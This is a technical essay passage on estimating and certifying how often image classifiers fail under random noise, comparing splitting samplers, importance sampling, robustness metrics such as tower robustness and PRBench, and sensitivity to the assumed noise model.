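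With a large set of tests, the evaluator can use the number of refusals to estimate an upper limit on the number of false certificates, without knowing how many candidates are bad. On average, at least 99% of bad candidates fail a test at α = 0.01, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 1/99 of the expected number of refusals. If 9,000 of 10,000 images pass, up to about 10 of the certificates might be false. If only 300 pass, up to about 98 might be. The earlier example with 1,000 networks has 981 refusals, so the limit is about 10 false certificates out of 19.

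Some claims fail if even one certificate is false, such as a manufacturer's claim that every image in a set meets the limit. Dividing an overall error rate of 1% equally among 10,000 images gives each test an error rate of one in a million. Under the failure-free rule, such a test needs three times as many draws per image as a 1% test, since ln(10⁶) is 13.8 and ln(100) is 4.6. The Holm–Bonferroni correction that Bhardwaj uses for agents is slightly less strict.

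The share of certified images can look very good when the average failure probability does not. Take 99 images with a failure probability of 10⁻¹² and one with 10⁻². At a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, 99% of the images meet the requirement. The average is

(99 × 10⁻¹² + 10⁻²)/100 ≈ 10⁻⁴,

and practically all of it comes from the one fragile image. If the system meets all these images equally often, it will fail about once in 10,000 uses. Improving the other 99 images would make no noticeable difference to that rate, while fixing the fragile one would nearly eliminate failures.

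An evaluator can also miss the fragile images. If they make up 1% of the images the system will process, a random test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The evaluator would then report an average of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴, however precisely the splitting algorithm measured each image. To estimate the average, it is usually better to use network calls to test more images than to measure each one more precisely.

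### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim propose replacing the share of certified images with an average of this kind. They object that the share depends on p_c and α, so two developers who choose different values cannot compare their results, and a developer can improve the score by choosing lenient values. Their alternative, "tower robustness", is the probability that a network correctly classifies a random noisy copy of a random image. The name comes from the tower law, which states that averaging within each image's neighbourhood and then across images gives the overall average. The correct answer is the image's true label, so an image that the network misclassifies even without noise counts against the network. Wang and colleagues had already used essentially the same measure.

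Although tower robustness itself does not depend on p_c or α, Mu and Lim bound it with tests that do. Let C be the share of images that pass a test, and A the share whose failure probability really is at most p_c. Images in the second group may all pass, and at most a share α of the others do, so

C ≤ A + α(1 − A), and therefore A ≥ (C − α)/(1 − α).

The network is right at least 1 − p_c of the time on the images counted in A. Assuming the worst about all the others gives

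tower robustness ≥ (1 − p_c)(C − α)/(1 − α).

A sign error in Mu and Lim's derivation puts 1 + α in the denominator of their lower bound, which is still valid but lower than it needs to be. Their upper bound is 1 − p_c + p_c C/(1 − α), which cannot fall below 1 − p_c.

They applied the bounds to networks trained in six ways, using 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, a network trained with CVaR, which concentrates on the noisy copies with the highest loss, had the best lower bound, at just over 90.6%. A network trained on images altered by the PGD attack came second, at slightly over 80%. With the default settings (p_c = α = 0.1), the printed bound cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes, so these results must come from stricter settings.

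The bounds are useful for combining statistical and formal results. If a verifier has proved the network robust on an image, that image has no failing inputs, so the evaluator can count it in C without sampling. Without a formal proof, I see little reason to use the bounds. In the example with one fragile image in 100, tower robustness is 99.99%, but the lower bound cannot exceed 99% unless the fragile image also passes, because it is calculated as if the network were always wrong on any image that fails the test.

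A direct estimate is simpler and takes less computation. Running the network on one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images estimates tower robustness with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points if the true value is 90%. Testing every image at p_c = 0.01 and α = 0.1 would take at least 230 draws per image, or 2.3 million network calls, and would produce only a bound. Mu and Lim make a good case for exact tests on individual images, but tower robustness, their own metric, is better suited to estimation.

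### How PRBench counts failures

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on a much larger scale, using 229 networks with 10 architectures, trained on 7 datasets. It uses 100 noisy copies of each test image and reports two results for each network. One is the average share of copies that the network classifies correctly. The other is the share of images for which the network's error rate on the copies is within a tolerance of 10%, 5% or 1%. Both leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise.

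The averages use many draws in total, so noise sampling adds little error to them. The share of images within a tolerance is less reliable because it depends on a separate decision about each image. At the 1% tolerance, an image counts as robust if at most one of its 100 copies fails. An image with a 2% failure probability passes 40% of the time. Even if no copy fails, the failure probability could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Mu and Lim criticize an earlier paper for this procedure, which compares an estimate with a limit and ignores the estimate's uncertainty. The procedure may be adequate for comparing training methods over thousands of images, but it does not certify any individual image.

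Leaving out misclassified images changes the ranking of the four networks in the table, all ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. "Stays correct" is the average that Zhang and colleagues report. Multiplying it by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. This share is close to tower robustness when the noise is small.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | Right both times, noise 0.03 | Stays correct, noise 0.12 | Right both times, noise 0.12 |
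|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 61.4% |
| PGD attack | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of 0.03, training against the PGD attack has the best reported average but the lowest share of cases that are right both times. This explains why Mu and Lim rank CVaR above PGD training on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues rank PGD training above CVaR.

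Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that a network that stays wrong under noise is not robust in any meaningful sense. But one of the papers they quote in support says that a misclassified image should have zero robustness, which is a reason to count such images as failures, as tower robustness does, rather than exclude them.

Their results appear to mix the two conventions. They report that, for the PGD-trained network at noise 0.03, average robustness is 11.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Adding this gap to the test average of 99.6% would give an impossible training average of 111%. The gap makes sense if the comparison includes misclassified images, since 83.5% plus 11.4 points is about 95%.

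The choice of measure matters for their main conclusion, that training against attacks usually improves robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, so those methods may be little needed in practice. Someone who expects noise of about 0.03 would get more correct answers from the network trained on random noise. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network is clearly better by either measure.

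## How far both answers depend on the sampler and the noise model

Splitting starts each new particle as a copy of an old one. If the sampler's moves do not carry the copy far enough from the original, both the estimate of p and the test of p against p_c become unreliable. PRBench avoids this problem by drawing its noisy copies independently. Both answers also apply only to the noise that the evaluator chose to simulate, which may differ from the noise in actual use.

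### How slow moves make failures look rare

A noise box might contain two groups of high-scoring inputs separated by a thin gap of very low scores. In 95% of the box, the scores rise towards a peak of −1, so no inputs there fail. In the other 5%, they rise above zero, and a fifth of the inputs there fail. The failure probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

An evaluator runs the Last Particle test on this network with two particles, 64 rounds and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰. Both particles start in the larger part with probability 0.95², or 0.90. Each replacement particle moves in short steps, and the algorithm rejects every step into the gap, so the particles climb towards −1 and stay there. The run reaches round 64 and the test certifies the network, although its failure probability is a hundred million times p_c. The false certification rate was supposed to be at most 1%, but it is at least 90% with two particles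 and at least 36% with 20. Crude Monte Carlo would need only about 300 draws to find a failure with 95% probability.

An estimate from the same particles would fall below the floor, P_min, and come out as zero.

The average over many runs can still be correct. Tit and colleagues (2023) attribute the tendency to underestimate rare events to variance, with a few very large estimates balancing many low ones. If 90% of runs in the example return practically zero and the average is right, the others must average about ten times p. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that a version of splitting for the paths of Markov chains is right on average for any score function and any number of particles. This helps someone who averages hundreds of runs, but it does not guarantee the cap α, which depends on how often a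 single run comes out too low.

*SCARCE* offers a guarantee that holds under early stopping, but it limits only how often the running estimate rises far above the true probability. The proof assumes that each level's factor is not too high on average, so it allows factors that are too low. An evaluator could use such a bound to show that the failure probability is at least some value, but a certificate needs an upper limit. Overestimates do happen, though. Standard subset simulation (the engineering name for this kind of splitting) systematically counted too many failures on MNIST when compared with a large crude Monte Carlo sample.

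In 2021, Tit and colleagues described the guarantees of their test as non-asymptotic in sample size. With ideal particles, the cap holds whether there are two particles or two thousand. But it holds only asymptotically in the number of moves, because a copy becomes independent of its parent only as that number grows without limit. With the test's proposal, (g + a·w)/√(1 + a²), each accepted move multiplies the correlation between the copy and its parent by roughly 1/√(1 + a²). If a is 0.1 and the algorithm accepts all 40 moves, the correlation is still about 0.82. If a is 0.5, it falls to about 0.01, but longer moves land below the current level more often, and the algorithm rejects those.

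### Moving particles with gradients

A random step in 784 dimensions mostly changes the image in ways that hardly affect the score. The network's gradient, which back-propagation computes efficiently, gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. Tit and colleagues built their 2023 estimator around the gradient.

Ordinary splitting cannot use the gradient in this way, because its levels are hard cut-offs. An input just above the level and one far above it are equally acceptable, so the density has no slope to follow. The 2023 estimator replaces the cut-off with a gradual penalty:

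V(x) = max{0, −s(x)}.

The penalty is zero for a failing input and grows as the score falls below zero. The particles then follow the density

π_β(x) = e^(−βV(x)) π(x) / Z_β, where Z_β = E[e^(−βV(X))]

and X is a draw from the noise model. The parameter β acts as an inverse temperature. At β = 0 there is no penalty, the density is the noise model itself, and Z₀ = 1. An input with a score of −2.7 has a weight of 0.067 at β = 1 and about 10⁻⁶ at β = 5, while a failing input always has a weight of 1. As β goes to infinity only the failures keep any weight, so Z_β approaches p.

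The estimator reaches p through a series of increasing values of β:

p = (Z_β₁/Z₀) × (Z_β₂/Z_β₁) × … × (p/Z_β_K).

Each ratio is an average that the particles can estimate. To go from β to β′, the algorithm gives each particle the weight w = e^(−(β′ − β)V(x)), and the mean weight estimates Z_β′/Z_β. The last ratio is the share of particles that fail. One round has four steps:

1. Choose β′ so that the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², equals a set share of N. Tit and colleagues found that 80% to 95% worked well. If β′ is too large, a few particles carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes erratic.
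2. Multiply the running estimate by the mean weight.
3. Keep each particle with probability w divided by the largest weight, and replace the others with copies of survivors.
4. Move every particle T times.

The moves use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the particle as a ball rolling over a surface of height U(x) = βV(x) − ln π(x). The algorithm gives the ball a random momentum and simulates its path in L short steps. In each one it uses the gradient to update the momentum by half a step, moves the ball, and updates the momentum by another half step. It accepts the end point with probability

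min{1, e^(H_old − H_new)},

where H is the height plus half the squared momentum. A perfect simulation would leave H unchanged, so the ball can travel a long way with little risk of rejection. With L = 1 the method becomes a Langevin move, which takes one gradient-guided step and adds random noise.

Tit and colleagues first tried a linear model whose failure probability p they knew exactly. The score is u·x − τ, where u is a unit vector and x has independent standard normal entries, so p = Φ(−τ). They ran each method 200 times and counted every gradient evaluation as two network calls. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods were more accurate when calls were few, but their advantage disappeared as the number of calls grew. At p = 10⁻¹², the gradient methods remained clearly more accurate.

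On MNIST, with noise of half-width 0.15 around one image, the 2018 method gave very low estimates when it made few moves per round. The estimates rose steadily with more moves and matched the new method's mean at 500 moves or more. The Hamiltonian version needed only 10 moves, and its results varied much less. That is 50 times fewer moves, but the reduction in network calls is smaller because one Hamiltonian move can take several gradient evaluations.

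The true value of p was unknown here. The reference value came from a long run of the Hamiltonian method itself, and it is more convincing because the older sampler eventually agreed with it. The comparison also uses the mean of log₁₀ p̂, which is below the logarithm of the mean whenever runs vary. Part of the older method's shortfall could therefore be scatter rather than bias, but either would mislead an evaluator who makes only one run.

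The gradient methods also need enough moves per round. Both gave estimates that were too low with one move and close to the reference with five. Unlike the 2018 method, they require access to the network's internals.

The 2018 code returned zero on the ResNet18 image, although failing inputs exist. Tit and colleagues did not run a test on this image, but a test with the 2018 sampler would probably have certified it at any critical level above the floor, even one well below the true p. Since more particles and more moves still gave zero, repeating the test would probably have produced the same certificate.

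This inference does not apply directly to the 2021 test, which uses a different move. The 2023 comparison includes a random-walk variant with the same proposal as the 2021 test, and this variant clearly underestimated p on MobileNetV2. On ResNet18 its estimates were closer, but they varied more than those of the gradient methods. The 2021 test made only 20 such moves per new particle on ImageNet photographs, so these results are a reason to trust its ImageNet certificates less, although they come from one image per network.

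### Importance sampling guided by attacks

An adversarial attack searches directly for failing inputs, and importance sampling can use the inputs it finds. Thales Group's *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package for estimating failure probabilities, includes an importance sampling estimator that first searches for the most probable failure point, x*. Adversarial attacks are one of the search methods it offers. When the noise is standard normal, x* is the failing point closest to zero.

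The usual next step is to draw inputs from a normal distribution with its centre at x* instead of at zero. The weight of each failure is then

π(x)/q(x) = exp(−x·x* + ‖x*‖²/2).

In the linear model with τ = 4.75, where p is 10⁻⁶, half of the shifted draws fail. A failing draw at x* has a weight of about 10⁻⁵, and failing draws further out have smaller weights. Given the variance of the weighted failures, about 540 draws give a relative error of 10%, compared with 10⁸ for crude Monte Carlo. The search for x* takes additional calls.

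Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, report accurate estimates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compare their method with two classical approximations, FORM and SORM, which replace the edge of the failing region near x* with a flat or curved surface. They acknowledge that their method needs an effective attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

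The failure on ImageNet may be due to the distance between x* and most failing noise vectors. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a random noise vector has a length of about 388, while x* may be only a few units from zero. Nearly all failing noise vectors are then hundreds of units from x*, and x* can represent them only if the edge of the failing region stays almost flat over that distance. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also stresses how hard it is to apply classical reliability methods to data with so many dimensions.

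The attack may also find only one of several failing regions. Suppose the linear model also fails on the opposite side, when u·x ≤ −4.75, which doubles p to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A draw centred on one side reaches the other with probability about 10⁻²¹, so in practice the estimate is always close to 10⁻⁶, half the true value. Repeated runs agree closely, and the confidence interval is narrow but excludes the true value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns about this underestimation, which standard diagnostics do not detect.

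An evaluator can sample around the most probable failing point of every region, as Bai and colleagues do. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) finds these points with a second network trained to recognize dangerous inputs. For a traffic sign classifier, this took over 600 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo. A more conservative variant deliberately makes the learned region too large, which gives an upper bound on p. A certificate needs an upper bound, but the proof of this one requires that a failing input still fails when any of its coordinates moves further from zero in the same direction. This assumption is hard to justify for pixels, and the bound loosens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

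Another safeguard is to take some draws from the original noise model, π. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a "defensive mixture" to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the draws come from π, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw cannot dominate the estimate. But the mixture does little to find a region that nobody suspected, because only that tenth of the draws can be relied on to reach it. Ruling out such a region therefore takes ten times as many draws as the failure-free rule.

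Splitting has a similar weakness. If the failures form an isolated spot surrounded by low scores, the particles leave that area in the early rounds and short moves cannot bring them back. A certificate at 10⁻¹⁰ after 2,600 network calls is therefore credible only if the scores rise gradually towards the failures and the moves can follow that rise.

### Changing the noise model

Even results from a perfect sampler hold only for the assumed noise model, and the probabilities of rare failures are very sensitive to that model. In the linear model, if the real noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and one of 10⁻¹² becomes about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 80 times larger. A 10% relative error from the sampler is negligible by comparison.

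The shape of the noise distribution matters too. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise, all limited to 16/255 per pixel value. The table shows the results, converted to average failure probabilities for images that each network classifies correctly without noise.

| Network | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Learned |
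|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 23.7% |
| WideResNet50 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 18.7% |
| ResNet50 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| VGG16 | 6.6% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 25.5% |

With a limit of 4%, ResNet18 would pass under uniform noise and fail under Gaussian noise. The noise model also affects rankings. ResNet18 is the best of the four under uniform noise but third under the learned noise, where ResNet50 is the best.

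The last column comes from their proposal for evaluators who do not know the noise distribution. The evaluator specifies a set of admissible distributions and takes the highest failure probability that any of them produces. If that probability is within the limit, the network meets the limit under every distribution in the set.

Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution using a mixture of Gaussians whose centres, spreads and proportions can depend on the image and its label. They train the mixture to reduce the network's margin in favour of the correct class, and a final step keeps the noise within the limit. They then draw noise from the trained mixture and measure failures on test images. Because the training uses ordinary images and no recordings of real noise, the learned distribution shows what could go wrong within the limit and need not resemble the noise a real camera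 produces.

The answer also depends on which distributions are admissible. If the set includes distributions that always add the same perturbation to a given image, the evaluator is again measuring worst-case robustness, and an attack succeeds on practically every image for these four networks. A narrower set gives a less pessimistic answer but requires a justification for excluding the other distributions.

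The published estimates are also less conservative than the definition requires. Noise that can depend on both image and label should be at least as harmful as noise that depends on the label alone, because the second is a special case of the first. But for ResNet18, the search found a failure probability of 35.1% with label-dependent noise and only 23.7% with both, so it must have missed worse distributions. Using a different network to supply the image features also changed the ResNet18 result from 23.7% to 13.6%. These figures are evidence that p can be at least this high within the noise limit, but they are not upper bounds, so they cannot support a certificate for every distribution in the set.

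### Rotations, colour shifts and blur

Independent noise on each pixel is a poor model of a camera shaking on a bumpy road. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) instead defines the noise model over the settings of a transformation. For rotation, the evaluator draws an angle between −35° and 35°, rotates the image and runs the network. The same procedure works for shifting, scaling, blurring and changes of colour or brightness. The failure probability is then the probability of drawing a setting that causes an error. Each draw involves only a few numbers instead of thousands.

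PRoA tests whether this probability is below 5%. After n draws it computes the share of stable results and a margin of error,

ε = √{[0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n},

where δ is the error rate. It certifies the image if the share minus ε is at least 95%, refuses if the share plus ε is below 95%, and otherwise draws again. The margin stays valid however long the test continues, as in a confidence sequence. It is also very wide for rare failures. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the formula requires about 3,800 draws to certify an image that never fails, whereas the failure-free rule needs about 180.

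PRoA also counts some correct answers as failures. It treats a result as stable only if no class probability changes by as much as half the original gap between the top two classes. If the network first gives 0.7 and 0.2 to its top two classes, the allowed change is 0.25, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 counts as a failure even if that class is still ahead.

Zhang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three ResNet18 networks. The table shows the share of images certified at δ = 10⁻⁴ for two of the networks, one trained normally and one trained on images altered by the PGD attack.

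| Transformation | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 32.0% | 15.4% |
| Shifting | 79.4% | 61.7% |
| Scaling | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Brightness and contrast | 84.1% | 35.7% |
| Blur | 3.4% | 18.8% |

PRBench found that training against attacks usually helps against random pixel noise. Here the attack-trained network does better only on blur, and on brightness and contrast it gets fewer than half as many certificates. An evaluator who tested only pixel noise could easily choose the wrong network for a camera that moves or works in changing light.

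On ImageNet, PRoA certified 57.8% of images for the network ResNetV2-50 under rotation. The paper describes this as the share of images with a failure probability above 5%, which is backwards, because images that passed should have a failure probability below 5%.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Repeated runs are the easiest check. The Thales Group package lets the user set the number of repetitions and estimate how much the results vary. If they vary widely, a single run cannot be trusted, but close agreement may only mean that every run misses the same region. In the example with two groups of high-scoring inputs, ten runs with two particles each would all start in the wrong part 36% of the time. If one run in ten gives a much higher estimate than the others, the evaluator should not discard it as an outlier, since it may be the only one that found the failures. For the same reason, the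 evaluator should average the estimates themselves rather than their logarithms.

The evaluator can check the moves more directly with longer chains, doubling the number of moves per particle until the estimate stops rising. On MNIST, this would have shown that the 2018 method's estimates were too low at any setting well below 500 moves. For a hypothesis test, the evaluator can rerun a sample of the certified images with longer chains and count how many lose their certificates. A stable result is not conclusive, because particles that cannot cross a gap in 40 moves may not cross it in 4,000.

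Cases with a known p can reveal this problem. The linear model is a good start because the evaluator can give it as many dimensions as the real input and set p to any value. But it is an easy case, with a single failing region and scores that rise steadily towards it. To make it harder, the evaluator can add a large second region where the scores rise to −1 and stop. Nothing in that region fails, so p stays the same. If the sampler now returns a much lower estimate, its samples have got stuck there. To check a hypothesis test, the evaluator can set p equal to p_c, run the test a few thousand times and see whether the rate of false certification is below α.

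Crude Monte Carlo can check part of a splitting calculation on the actual network. The two methods can be compared either with the noise increased until failures are common, or at an early level with the noise unchanged. For example, if a splitting run puts the probability of scoring −2.3 or more at 10⁻³, 100,000 independent draws will estimate the same probability to within about 10%. If the two estimates disagree, the run has already gone wrong by that level, though agreement does not prove that the later levels are right.

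An attack provides a check that does not depend on the particles. If the attack finds a failing point, importance sampling around that point estimates the probability of the nearby failing region, which is at most p. If this estimate is reliably above the one from splitting, splitting has underestimated p. If it is lower, the evaluator learns little, because the attack may have found only a small part of the failures.

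The best way to check the noise model is to compare it with recorded noise from the sensor the system will use. Where recordings are scarce, the evaluator can repeat the assessment with several plausible distributions and with the noise scale 10% higher and lower. The evaluator should then report the range of results alongside any estimate, and issue a certificate only if the network passes under every noise model they consider plausible.
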